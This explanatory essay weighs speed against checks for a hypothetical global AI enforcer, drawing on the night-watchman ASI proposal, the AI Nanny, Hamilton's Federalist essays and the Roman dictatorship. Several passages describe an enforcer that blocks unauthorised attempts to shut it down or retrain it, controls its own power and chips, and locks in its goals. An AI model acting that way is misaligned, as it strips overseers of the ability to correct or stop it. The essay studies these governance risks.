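# Emergency powers and the tradeoff between speed and checks for a global enforcer

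## What is a global enforcer, and why would it need emergency powers?

A global enforcer is a single authority with worldwide reach and a narrow mandate to prevent certain catastrophes, such as a world war or the release of an engineered plague. No such body exists. The idea is related to world government, one political authority over all of humankind. World government has attracted kings, popes and philosophers since ancient times but has arguably never existed either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. A global enforcer would do much less than a world government, acting only against a short list of dangers and leaving schools, taxes and ordinary crime to existing states.

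Several proposals give the job to an AI system. The usual reasoning is that as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, while human agencies find it harder to monitor them. Some of these dangers could also grow faster than anyone could approve a response. An enforcer might therefore need emergency powers, meaning authority to act in a crisis without the usual approvals or limits. States have long used such powers, often with bad results.

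### The night watchman

Eric Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, sketches one such enforcer in some detail in the post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Neyman supposes that people have learned to align AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals they give it, and asks what they should then do with it.

Neyman imagines a tense world in which, for instance, the United States and China are racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human. The transition from mostly human decision-making to ASI takes a year or two, and war looks possible, if not likely. Neyman proposes that a leading power, or preferably a coalition of them, build one such system and confine it to keeping the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a US-China treaty. The name comes from the night-watchman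 state, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force so that it can continue to protect them.

The watchman's central duties are to stop countries from invading one another, to stop large-scale bioterrorism, and to stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might work against it. It would either block the rival system's training or audit the system closely enough to trust it. National police would still handle one-off murders. In Neyman's example of enforcement, the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells Russia that the attack will fail because the watchman is far stronger. If Russia attacks anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone.

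The watchman also blocks attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agreed on. It stops countries from claiming parts of outer space too early, on the ground that nobody today would honour a treaty from 1700 in which England traded Canada for the Milky Way. It prevents other permanent arrangements, such as an AI-enforced dictatorship, and stops extortion in negotiations between countries. These tasks require surveillance, which Neyman wants to be as unintrusive as possible. They also require the watchman to keep improving itself, and as it improves, it can let others build stronger AI.

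No list of duties can settle every case. One commenter on the post asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Neyman would settle foreseeable disputes through explicit compromises in the founding document. For example, China might sign only if the document exempts an invasion of Taiwan, a concession Neyman considers sad but perhaps necessary. Ambiguities that turn up later would go to something like a court, made up of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help. Alternatively, the founders could tell the watchman how to resolve doubts by itself. It might simulate a particular panel of people and do what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, in proportion to their power.

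Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would take a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman wants either change to be hard, but doesn't want the text to name the United States or China, since they may not matter much in a hundred years.

Neyman acknowledges that the proposal doesn't settle how to appoint the interpreters, how to word the conditions for amendment, when to open space to claims, or what comes after the watchman. A world government might, but Neyman would leave that decision to people with much smarter AI advisers. Another gap matters more for emergency powers: the basic proposal provides for arguments about what the rules mean, but has no procedure for a country that accepts the rules and complains that the watchman got the facts wrong and destroyed its weapons needlessly, although one variant splits the work among several AI systems, one of which checks each action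 against the mandate.

### Acting first and answering later

In the Polish example, the watchman destroys an army's weapons without asking anyone's permission. People routinely accept limited emergency powers, as when a fire crew breaks down a door without asking the owner. Normally there is a prior check, an approval that the actor must get before acting. For example, a police officer asks a judge for a warrant before searching a house. When there is no time for that, review after the fact can replace it. The reviewer judges an act that has already happened and can undo it, compensate for it or punish it, as when a football referee watches the replay and cancels a goal.

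A sunset clause ends a power or measure on a set date unless someone renews it. A default rule determines what happens if the reviewing body does not reach a decision.

Default rules can determine who holds power. Under Neyman's rule, the watchman retires only if the major powers reach a consensus, so any one of them that likes its rulings can keep it in place against the wishes of all the others. If the watchman instead lapsed after twenty years unless the same powers agreed to renew it, a single dissenter could remove it, possibly in the middle of the danger it was there to prevent.

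Some designs do set an end date. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a mildly superhuman system that would hold dangerous technology in check and would have to give up control within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. This is only partly a sunset clause, because control of the world would pass to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people.

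All these devices matter because waiting for approval lets a real threat grow, while acting unchecked brings mistakes, abuse, and powers that outlast the crisis.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an extreme case of the danger of waiting, in which people settle other galaxies and news of an attack might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Some acts might also leave nobody alive to punish the attacker. One possible example, if physics allows it, is false vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter inside a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Forethought concludes that every probe should carry its own watchman, able to prevent such acts on the spot. The argument from delay is much weaker on Earth, where distances are short, but the argument from irreversibility still applies. If an engineered virus killed most of humanity, convicting those responsible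 would not undo the harm.

The risks of giving the enforcer emergency powers are more familiar. It could mistake a vaccine laboratory for a weapons laboratory, since the two may look much alike from a distance. Anyone who can influence the enforcer has a reason to get an enemy onto its list of threats. People also tend to find new uses for tools they already have. One commenter on Neyman's post suggested AI inspectors that could search anywhere for self-replicating weapons and then lose their memory of everything else they had seen. Another replied that a promise to search only for bioweapons is untrustworthy by default, and that even if it starts out true, the precedent will tempt people to search for other things. AI inspectors do have an advantage here, since nobody can wipe a human inspector's memory, but the wipe protects people only if someone other than the enforcer can confirm that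 it happened.

The right balance between speed and checks depends on the threat and the remedy. An army usually takes weeks to gather at a border, which leaves time for some kind of vote before anyone fires on it, but a virus already spreading in an airport leaves very little time. Closing a laboratory for two days is easy to reverse, but if the enforcer mistakenly strips a country of its missiles, that country may be defenceless against its neighbour before anyone hears its appeal. The case for skipping prior checks is therefore much stronger for some of the enforcer's duties than for others, and a mandate that grants the same freedom of action for all of them gives the enforcer more power than the need for speed can justify.

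Both AI proposals include a mechanism that would act as a prior check and take almost no time. Goertzel's Nanny has a strong inhibition against any act that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and Neyman's watchman might consult its simulated panel. But the enforcer does the consulting itself, so if its model of what people would say is wrong, nobody else could notice the error before it acts.

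### How a world authority differs from a state

Much of what restrains a president or prime minister in an emergency lies outside the constitution, such as voters' ability to throw the government out afterwards. A global enforcer may have no voters. Neyman's watchman would answer to a consensus of major powers, so most countries and all individuals would have no formal say in changing it. A different design could give individuals a say, and Forethought imagines that a vote of everyone could add prohibitions to its watchmen's code. But the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would get worse under a world government.

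Other countries also limit the damage when an ordinary state goes bad. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists several ways this happens. Rivals overtake or invade the state, some of its people emigrate, technology spreads in from abroad, and the sight of more successful societies encourages reformers at home. None of these would work in a bad "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The Cato Institute also argues that people whom a world government harms cannot leave for another country.

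A narrow enforcer would leave some of this intact. People could still move from a badly run country to a better one, and countries could still copy each other's successes. But they could not move out of the enforcer's reach or find an ally strong enough to resist it, since one of its duties is to stop such an ally from arising. A country that built its own ASI as insurance against the enforcer's mistakes would become a target for doing so. One of Neyman's commenters noticed a related difficulty about retirement. The terms of any negotiated exit depend on what happens if the talks fail. At present war is the last resort, and if the enforcer rules out war, those terms will depend heavily on what replaces it.

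Insiders can also restrain a ruler, since even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could end this dependence. An institution could give AI systems every task necessary for its survival, store its goals in many places with digital error correction, and start fresh copies of the original system to check whether the working ones had drifted from those goals. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, the paper concludes, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. The paper claims only that this would be feasible and does not address how likely it is.

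"Emergency" also means something different for a global enforcer. A national emergency is supposed to interrupt ordinary government, which resumes afterward. The enforcer has no ordinary government to return to, because its only job is to intervene in crises.

### The case that it would be safer than a state

Defenders of the idea think these comparisons are overstated. The watchman would have few of the powers of a state, which can tax, conscript, imprison, make war, and extend its own functions by passing a law. Neyman's intuition is that building it would not lock in much, because it "doesn't decide how to allocate the universe" and mostly just keeps the peace, leaving the big choices to a later, safer and wiser humanity. The major powers would write its duties together, inspect its training for backdoors, and keep an agreed way to amend or retire it, which is far more scrutiny than most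 states had when they began.

A second part of the defence is that an AI enforcer might not behave like a human institution. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers. A superintelligent singleton could act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. Goertzel goes further and says that the maxim about power corrupting describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. An AI might also interpret its mandate more faithfully than any court. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares having an AI enforce a constitution to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, asking them what the US Constitution means, and treating their answer as final.

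This argument holds to some extent if the AI really is aligned, because an enforcer that doesn't want power removes one of the oldest reasons to fear emergency powers. But such an enforcer could still make honest mistakes, and the framers' ghosts would not always help, since Madison and Hamilton disagreed within a few years about whether their Constitution allowed a national bank.

The argument also depends on the Nanny having no rivals, which is what worries critics. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this holds for systems that compete with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. Bostrom counts the absence of rivals as the loss of a safeguard. Goertzel and Bostrom can both be right, because an enforcer without rivals may have one less motive to grab power, but there would be no rival to stop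 it if it went wrong for some other reason.

The mandate is also broader than the name suggests. Another commenter on Neyman's post objected that space claims and "underhanded" bargaining have little to do with a night watchman, and that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense. Even the core duties limit only the enforcer's purposes, not its power, because to carry them out it must watch laboratories and data centres everywhere and stay stronger than every army.

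Forethought concedes much of this about its own version, which it calls a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to change may close off moral and social progress, while rogue actors will get around one that is too thin or too easy to change. A bug shared by all the watchmen would put every settlement at risk at once. Forethought expects that provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits will eventually be possible, and says it would probably oppose the plan if they are not. It would not trust any government with such power today, because surveillance that finds terrorists can also find political dissidents.

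## Why did Hamilton want executive power in one person's hands?

In the winter of 1787–88, Americans were debating whether to adopt a new Constitution that put one elected president in charge of the executive branch. Alexander Hamilton, a delegate to the convention that drafted it, defended having a single executive in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays he wrote with James Madison and John Jay. People still turn to these essays for the argument that urgent work should go to a single decision-maker. Much of that argument applies to a global enforcer, but Hamilton attached conditions that an enforcer would struggle to meet.

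### Energy

Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (March 1788) that a republic needs a vigorous executive to repel invasions, enforce its laws, and protect property and liberty. To those who thought such an executive did not belong in a republic, he replied that even the Roman republic had often resorted to a dictator. He thought a feeble executive would carry out the laws feebly, which meant bad government however good the constitution looked on paper.

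Hamilton called the quality an executive needs "energy" and gave it four ingredients. Unity means that one person is in charge. Duration means a term long enough for that person to act with resolve and for the public to judge the results. Adequate support means a salary that the legislature can't raise or cut to pressure the president. Competent powers means enough authority to do the job.

Most of the essay is about unity. Hamilton wrote that one man will generally show more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that every extra person reduces these qualities. A country can lose unity by splitting the office between equals, as Rome did with its two consuls, or by naming one person and requiring him to get a council's consent. Most of Hamilton's opponents wanted a council. He thought this nearly as bad as two equal chiefs, because a faction on the council could obstruct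 everything, and even honest differences of opinion would cause delay. Since the council would have to consent before the executive could act, this is an early argument against prior checks on executive action.

The historical evidence for a single executive is thin, as Hamilton more or less admitted. The Achaeans in Greece tried having two praetors and went back to one. The Roman consuls quarrelled, but less than he would have expected. He attributed this to their shared class interest and their habit of dividing the work, with one staying in Rome while the other took a distant command. He then turned to human nature, arguing that people often oppose a plan because they had no part in it or dislike its author, and that if they were consulted and then overruled, they treat further opposition as a point of honour.

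This part of the argument depends on vanity, which AI systems might not have. Suppose three AI systems had to agree before the enforcer destroyed an army's weapons. The vote might take less than a second, and the losing system would have no pride to defend, so Hamilton's worry about delay is much weaker here than for human councils.

Hamilton also worried about collusion. He argued that a small council is no protection, since a clever leader can easily unite its members, and that Rome's ten decemvirs were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone. Three copies of the same AI model would be an extreme case of this problem, because they would tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement would look like confirmation. A vote among AI systems is a real check only if the systems are independent, which probably means that different people built them and that they don't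 all rely on the same information.

Hamilton wanted many people to make the laws slowly and one person to carry them out quickly. In a legislature, he wrote, a quick decision is more often an evil than a benefit. Disagreement there sometimes blocks a good law, but it also makes people think and restrains the majority, and the opposition has to stop once the law passes. If several people shared executive power, a dissenter could keep hindering the work at every step.

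A global enforcer fits Hamilton's scheme if its founders write the mandate slowly and the enforcer only carries out what they wrote. Neyman's watchman would not always fit, because in one version it resolves ambiguities in its mandate by itself. Deciding whether Chinese police officers in Taiwan count as an invasion, for example, is closer to making a rule than to carrying one out.

Some supporters of a single executive wanted to limit its powers even further. In the *Records of the Federal Convention* of 1787, John Rutledge favors putting one person in charge of the executive but opposes giving him the power of war and peace. James Wilson, who moved that the executive be a single person, also considered war and peace legislative matters. An enforcer that decides who the aggressor is and then disarms it would hold both executive power and the power of war and peace.

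### One head or three

Edmund Randolph of Virginia told the convention that a single executive was "the foetus of monarchy". He wanted three people from different parts of the country, arguing that the public would never trust one man and that regions far from him would suffer. George Mason, another Virginian, argued that if a rebellion broke out in New Hampshire while the only executive was a Georgian, people in New Hampshire would blame any delay in defending them on where he came from. A global enforcer would face the same suspicion on a larger scale. If the United States and China had built it, a slow response to an attack on India would look deliberate, even if a faulty sensor had caused it.

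Mason also doubted that unity was worth so much. He granted that secrecy and dispatch were great advantages, and that monarchies had more of them, but suspected that the advantages were greater in theory than in practice. He argued that the Greek cities had beaten Persia and the Dutch had outlasted Spain because citizens fight hard for their own laws. These are fair examples, but both were long wars, in which commitment can make up for slow decisions, so they are weak evidence about a pathogen that someone has to contain by the evening.

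Wilson replied that three equal chiefs would fight among themselves. He added that an odd number would not ensure a majority, since executive questions often have more than two sides and each man might choose a different one. Pierce Butler of South Carolina said that when Holland was threatened with invasion, its several military chiefs had pulled it in different directions, each wanting to send the troops to his own part of the country. Even Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, who favoured an advisory council, said that three executives would be "a general with three heads". On 4 June the states voted seven to three for a single person.

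Some opponents of the finished Constitution accepted a single executive but objected to how long one person might serve. The pseudonymous Federal Farmer agreed in *Federal Farmer, no. 14* (January 1788) that one man would be prompter and more responsible than a council, but wanted a single limited term because a president eligible for re-election would spend his time securing it. In *Cato IV*, another critic, Cato, cited Montesquieu's rule that the greater the power, the shorter the term should be, and that more than a year would be dangerous. Hamilton answered in *Federalist 72* that the hope of another term is one of the best reasons a president has to behave well.

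Both sides assumed the officeholder would want to stay in office. An AI enforcer that did not care about staying would have no motive to corrupt the system, but the prospect of renewal would not make it behave better either. If it secretly did care, an open-ended appointment would give people no fixed date for removing it.

### Who gets the blame

One of Hamilton's weightiest objections to a plural executive was that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to punish. A governor, for example, can say that his council overruled him. With one executive, the public knows who is responsible. Hamilton quoted the Swiss writer Jean-Louis de Lolme, who thought executive power "more easily confined when it is one".

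Hamilton's best example was his home state of New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a small council. In *The Federalist 77* (April 1788), he complained that the council met in private and that nobody could tell whom to blame for its many bad appointments. Under the new Constitution, the president would nominate in public and the Senate would accept or refuse, so the president alone would take the blame for a bad nomination, and the Senate for rejecting a good one.

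Gerry had already suggested another cure for the same problem, which was to record each councillor's opinion so that Congress could hold the councillor to account for it and impeach him. Madison wanted a council whose advice the executive could reject at his own peril. James Iredell, a North Carolina lawyer, accepted part of this in *Answers to Mr. Mason's Objections to the New Constitution* (1788). He noted that the Constitution already let the president demand written opinions from department heads, and that a written opinion is hard to explain away later. But he would hold only the president responsible for the decision, because he thought it unjust to punish an adviser for a sincere mistake and believed a council would let the president shift the blame.

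An enforcer made up of three AI systems could easily log every vote and the data behind it, which would remove much of Hamilton's objection to sharing the decision. But the log would have to be accurate, and someone outside the enforcer would have to be able to read it.

Hamilton listed secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, but he also condemned New York's council for meeting behind closed doors. These positions are compatible if an executive keeps its plans secret and discloses its actions afterwards. If a global enforcer announced which laboratory it meant to search, the people there could clear it out first. After the search, though, the public needs to know what the enforcer did and why.

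Some evidence has to stay secret indefinitely, however. Suppose the enforcer closes a laboratory and withholds its evidence because publishing it would teach others to make the same virus. Having one enforcer makes it clear who closed the laboratory, but the public still can't tell whether the closure was justified. Judging that would take reviewers who can see the secret evidence and are independent enough to say so if it is weak.

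Sometimes it may be unclear even who is responsible. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that government AI systems could act online without identifying themselves, so the victim of a hack might never learn that the government did it. Many people would also shape what an AI enforcer does. After a wrongful strike, the engineers could blame the mandate, its drafters could blame the interpreters, and the interpreters could blame the engineers.

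### The conditions of safety

Hamilton followed his four ingredients of energy with two conditions that make an executive safe in a republic, "a due dependence on the people" and "a due responsibility". In *The Federalist 77* he explained how the president would meet them. The president faces an election every four years. Congress can impeach him, remove him and bar him from future office, and an ordinary court can then try him, with his life and property at stake. The president also needs the Senate's consent where Hamilton most feared abuse. The main case in that essay is appointments, where the temptation to reward friends is strong and a few weeks' delay does little harm. Hamilton was therefore willing to accept a check before the president acts when speed mattered less.

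Patrick Henry thought these checks were too weak. In the *Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention* of June 1788, he warned that an ambitious president who commanded the army could easily make himself an absolute ruler. The natural reply is that Congress raises the army and can fund it for no more than two years at a time, and that its soldiers are citizens who may refuse to march on their own legislature. An enforcer with automated weapons would have no soldiers who could refuse, so Henry's objection would be much harder to answer.

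Most of Hamilton's other safeguards would work little better on Neyman's watchman. It has no voters, and a single major power can block its retirement, whereas a single senator can't block a president's removal if two-thirds of the Senate support it. A court can't imprison software, and the watchman would resist unauthorised attempts to retrain it or switch it off. Hamilton considered public censure even more important than punishment, but censure works on people who care about their reputations or want another term. The enforcer's human founders and operators would still care about such things, so they might have to be held responsible instead, provided that some court could reach them.

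Some of the things Hamilton thought gave an executive energy would also make an AI enforcer harder to remove. He wanted the president's salary secure so that Congress could not force him to obey by cutting his pay. For an AI enforcer, equally secure support would mean its own power stations and chip supply. Those would protect it from a government that wanted to disable it before an invasion, but they would also take away the simplest way for everyone else to stop it.

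### Powers without a fixed limit

Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 23* (December 1787) that the powers of national defence, such as raising armies, building fleets and directing both, "ought to exist without limitation". He reasoned that nobody can foresee every danger to a nation, so nobody can list in advance the means of meeting them. He thought that whoever is responsible for defence should have the means to provide it, and that the law should therefore set no fixed limit on those means unless someone can show that the dangers themselves fall within definite limits.

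This argument is about giving a large power to the federal government as a whole, which is very different from giving it to one person. The Constitution divides that power by letting Congress raise armies and declare war, while the president commands the forces that Congress provides.

A global enforcer would have a narrow mandate, which also changes Hamilton's argument, because the enforcer's goals would be limited even if its means were not. His reasoning still has some force for the means, because nobody can say exactly what it will take to contain a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

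*Brutus, no. 7*, by another pseudonymous opponent, answered sixteen days later that defence was not the only purpose of government, or even the most important one. The states needed money and authority to protect people from murderers and thieves, so Brutus wanted the federal government to have only as much power for defence as left the states able to do their own work. Brutus was arguing mainly about taxes, but the argument is also useful for designing a global enforcer, because people who can't predict a threat may still know what they don't want destroyed in fighting it. An enforcer's founders could leave its methods open while forbidding it to disable hospitals, for instance, or to take over national courts.

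Hamilton had already answered this objection in the essay Brutus was attacking. He argued that if a government is unfit to hold the powers its task requires, people should reject it rather than give it the task and withhold the powers. He said opponents should examine the structure of the proposed government instead of complaining about the extent of its authority. If the country proved too large for any government to hold such powers safely, he thought Americans should form several smaller confederacies.

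The world is much larger than the thirteen states. By Hamilton's test, if nobody can design a global enforcer that answers to the people it polices, it should be given a smaller job or not be built. This rule is too strict for powers that come in degrees, since an enforcer might be trustworthy enough to quarantine an airport but not to disarm a country.

### The unitary artificial executive

Even a single executive of the kind Hamilton wanted has to act through other people, who may be slow, confused or unwilling. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that this dependence on other people was always the real limit on presidential power and that AI could remove it.

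Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes five mechanisms. Four of them widen what a president can do:

- Fast AI-driven attacks would supply a constant reason for emergency powers, in a country that already has more than 40 national emergencies in force.
- Automated surveillance could catch every breach of the law. Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would punish people more severely than it intended.
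- The government could flood the public with persuasive messages tailored to each reader, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- In national security, AI decisions that nobody can explain would sit inside programmes that nobody outside may see. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's name for this, the "double black box".

The fifth mechanism is control over the executive branch. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, and even a diligent one has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. But engineers could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and then run every government memo through it. This would in effect apply the president's views to decisions as small as a wetlands permit or an organic food label. Officials could periodically check a sample of the model's decisions with the president to keep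 it accurate.

O'Keefe and colleagues explain that replacing human staff with AI systems would remove two checks on a president. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly because a later administration might prosecute them. They also disclose wrongdoing, as when conscientious insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. AI systems would by default obey their principals and keep secrets. A president would lose these checks gradually, while an AI enforcer could lack them from its first day.

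Most of this is a forecast. Only one of Rozenshtein's examples of the fifth mechanism has happened, and it is modest. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resignation. The president's model is a projection from that example, as are the lecture's scenarios, which include a cyber counterattack that ends in three minutes, before any officer hears of it, and a surveillance system that stays in place after the 48-hour crisis that justified it. Rozenshtein calls the argument forward-looking but not speculative, because the tools largely exist. In May 2026 he and his two co-authors wrote that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

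In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, Chief Justice John Roberts supported the ruling by quoting Hamilton's line about concealed faults. But Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the Court ruled narrowly the same day that the administration should have let a Federal Reserve director argue her case before firing her. Hamilton himself had told New Yorkers in *The Federalist 77* that removing officers would require the Senate's consent, which he thought would keep the administration stable, but Congress decided otherwise in 1789.

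Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction of the danger wrong. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he expects the greater power to come from information flowing up to one model that advises the president. He would build the model from separate agents, perhaps one for each department, so that one agent's error need not spread to the rest and an auditor can see which agent did what. This design brings back some of the plurality that Hamilton opposed, but in a form that makes blame easier to assign. DiNapoli also asks whether the Constitution allows a president to defer to such a model. A president who always followed it would be an executive in name only, the second of the two ways Hamilton said unity could be lost.

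Rozenshtein is less confident of his remedies than of his diagnosis. Congress could require its approval before the executive deploys powerful AI, end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, and require a human to take part in critical decisions. But presidents can veto such laws or read them narrowly, and the human may approve whatever the AI recommends. He also proposes an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems, more technical staff for Congress and the courts, audits of the companies that sell AI to the government, and AI systems designed to follow the law. But inspectors can fall under the influence of the agencies they inspect, and nobody has yet settled how to teach a model what following the law means. Courts could read the Constitution as allowing Congress to regulate the executive's AI. Above all, he wants lawyers to reconsider whether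 complete presidential control is desirable, since the friction of a large staff may help prevent tyranny.

An enforcer that must act in seconds has little time for checks before it acts, but some checks could happen during the action or afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI to report abuses to Congress automatically and to comply with court orders. Such an enforcer could send its evidence to outside judges while it was still closing a laboratory, and reopen the laboratory if they told it to. This would replace officials who leak or refuse orders, with almost no delay, but only if the enforcer could not alter the reports or ignore the judges' rulings.

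## How was the Roman dictatorship kept within limits, and why did the limits fail?

When Hamilton defended a strong executive, he pointed out that even the Roman Republic had often turned to a dictator. For about three centuries, a Roman dictator was a lawful, temporary official, though the word now means a tyrant. Rome normally divided power among many elected officials. The most senior were two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other. In a crisis, the Romans could put one man in charge until it was over.

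The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge (2023), in *Roman Dictatorship*, counts 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, while the historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85, held by roughly 70 men. The totals differ slightly because the records for some years are unclear. None of these dictators seized control of the state. The Romans then appointed no dictators for about 120 years, until two generals, Sulla and Julius Caesar, revived the title and used it to rule.

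### How the office worked

The process usually began in the Senate, a council of former officials that could advise but not command. If the senators thought a crisis called for a single leader, they advised the consuls to name one. The consuls almost always agreed, but in 431 BC they refused until the tribunes, officials who protected the common people, forced them to comply. The consuls still couldn't agree on whom to name, so they drew lots to decide which of them would choose.

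A consul could name anyone except himself as dictator, though he usually picked a former consul. He made the appointment alone and at night, according to Bellomo's (2022) review of Mark Wilson's book *Dictator*. Nobody knows quite why, but Wilson suggests the ritual marked the office as out of the ordinary.

Every dictator received a specific task, most often to fight a war. Some only held elections while both consuls were away, and others performed a religious ceremony, such as hammering a nail into a temple. Within his task, a dictator faced no veto from a colleague, and citizens lost their usual right to appeal to the people against a punishment. Livy, a Roman historian who lived centuries later, wrote that the common people were terrified when they first saw the axes carried in front of a dictator.

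Rome's other officials stayed in office under a dictator. Accounts of actual dictatorships show dictators working alongside sitting consuls, which contradicts the Greek historian Polybius's claim that every post except the tribunate lapsed. The dictator also appointed a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss. When the dictator resigned, the deputy's post ended too and the consuls carried on, so nobody had to rebuild the ordinary government.

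By the traditional account, a dictator had to resign when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. Cincinnatus, the famous example, is said to have left his plough in 458 BC to rescue a trapped Roman army and resigned after 15 days. It was normal for dictators to resign, though unusual to do so that quickly. In 494 BC, Manius Valerius won the war he had been appointed to fight, then urged the Senate to compromise with the common people, who were in revolt. When the senators refused, he resigned. In 216 BC, after a large part of the Senate had died in the Battle of Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator solely to enrol new senators. According to Livy, he said he had no authority to expel existing ones.

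A dictator could also use his power to delay. In 217 BC, with Hannibal's army loose in Italy, Quintus Fabius Maximus used his to avoid a battle he expected to lose. Many Romans hated this strategy, and the people voted to give his more aggressive deputy, Minucius, equal authority. Minucius soon got into trouble, and Fabius had to rescue him. Rome later abandoned the strategy and was disastrously defeated at Cannae. The episode illustrates Hamilton's case against divided command, though the Romans who told the story knew the outcome, which may have shaped their accounts.

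### Why did dictators give the power back?

The older explanation is that the rules worked. Its most influential defender was the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli. *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* from the 1510s, answers the charge that the office caused Rome's later tyranny. Machiavelli wrote that a dictator served briefly and dealt only with the danger he was appointed to meet. He could decide alone and punish without appeal, but he could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions. To seize more power, a dictator would have needed great wealth and many followers, and Machiavelli thought no citizen could acquire these in a republic that still obeyed its laws.

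Machiavelli also argued that a republic needs such an office because its officials must consult one another, which takes too long in some emergencies. Without a lawful way to act fast, a republic must either follow its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good once, but it sets a precedent that someone will later use to justify harm. He admired Venice, which let a few citizens settle urgent matters if they all agreed. He also thought it wise to let the consuls name the dictator, because they would resent being outranked less if they had made the choice themselves.

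Later writers made the rules sound stricter. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen wrote that a dictator had to leave office after six months or when the term of the consul who had named him ended, whichever came first. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter considered the Roman office the most successful emergency institution in history. He drew up eleven tests for modern emergencies, including that the people who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends, and that nobody should grant it without providing for its end.

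Several recent scholars think custom mattered at least as much. Marc de Wilde argues in *The Dictator's Trust* (2012) that moral and religious norms restrained dictators, above all *fides* (good faith or trustworthiness). The Romans worshipped Fides as a goddess and gave her a temple near Jupiter's on the Capitol. Van den Berge adds that an official who broke faith could face legal trouble as well as disgrace. Around 150 BC, for example, the Romans prosecuted the general Servius Sulpicius Galba for treachery against tribes in the Iberian Peninsula, although he escaped punishment.

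The best evidence against the older view concerns the six-month limit. De Wilde found that six of 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond it, and no surviving source mentions any controversy. Bellomo reports that Wilson thinks the limit may have applied to the first dictators and then fallen into disuse, because everyone expected a dictator to leave once he had finished his task. In the 66 cases Wilson could examine, only one dictator tried to stay in office beyond his mandate. These findings are consistent with each other if Romans cared whether a dictator left once his task was done and paid little attention to how long he had served.

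Wilson also argues that Sulla would not have risked breaking a real six-month rule, since doing so could have invalidated all his reforms. This argument is less convincing, because Sulla held office under a special law that set no time limit, and a new Roman law could override an old custom.

Nomi Claire Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, argues that law is only one of several things that constrain power. Van den Berge cites her finding that seven dictators passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, which Machiavelli had said a dictator could not do. But according to Devereaux, these early dictators had to put their proposed laws to an assembly of citizens. If Lazar and Devereaux are both right, a dictator could change the structure of government, but the assembly was still a formal check on him.

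One episode suggests that custom helped limit the dictatorship. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just bungled a military command, to name a dictator. Furious, he named his former slave, Claudius Glicia. The appointment was legally valid, and Glicia's name went into the official list, but he had to resign because Roman opinion would not accept him.

Another episode suggests that formal structure mattered. In 451 BC the Romans gave ten men, the decemvirs, extraordinary power to write a code of laws, and suspended the consuls and tribunes while they did it. According to tradition, a second board of ten refused to leave office and ruled as tyrants until a revolt removed them in 449. These men shared Cincinnatus's society and religion, so custom alone can't explain why dictators behaved better. Machiavelli thought the difference was that consuls and tribunes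 stayed in office to watch a dictator, while nobody was left to watch the ten. Recent studies of emergency power, including one by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, often begin with Machiavelli's chapter on the dictator but, as *Machiavelli Against Sovereignty* points out, tend to skip his chapters on the decemvirs.

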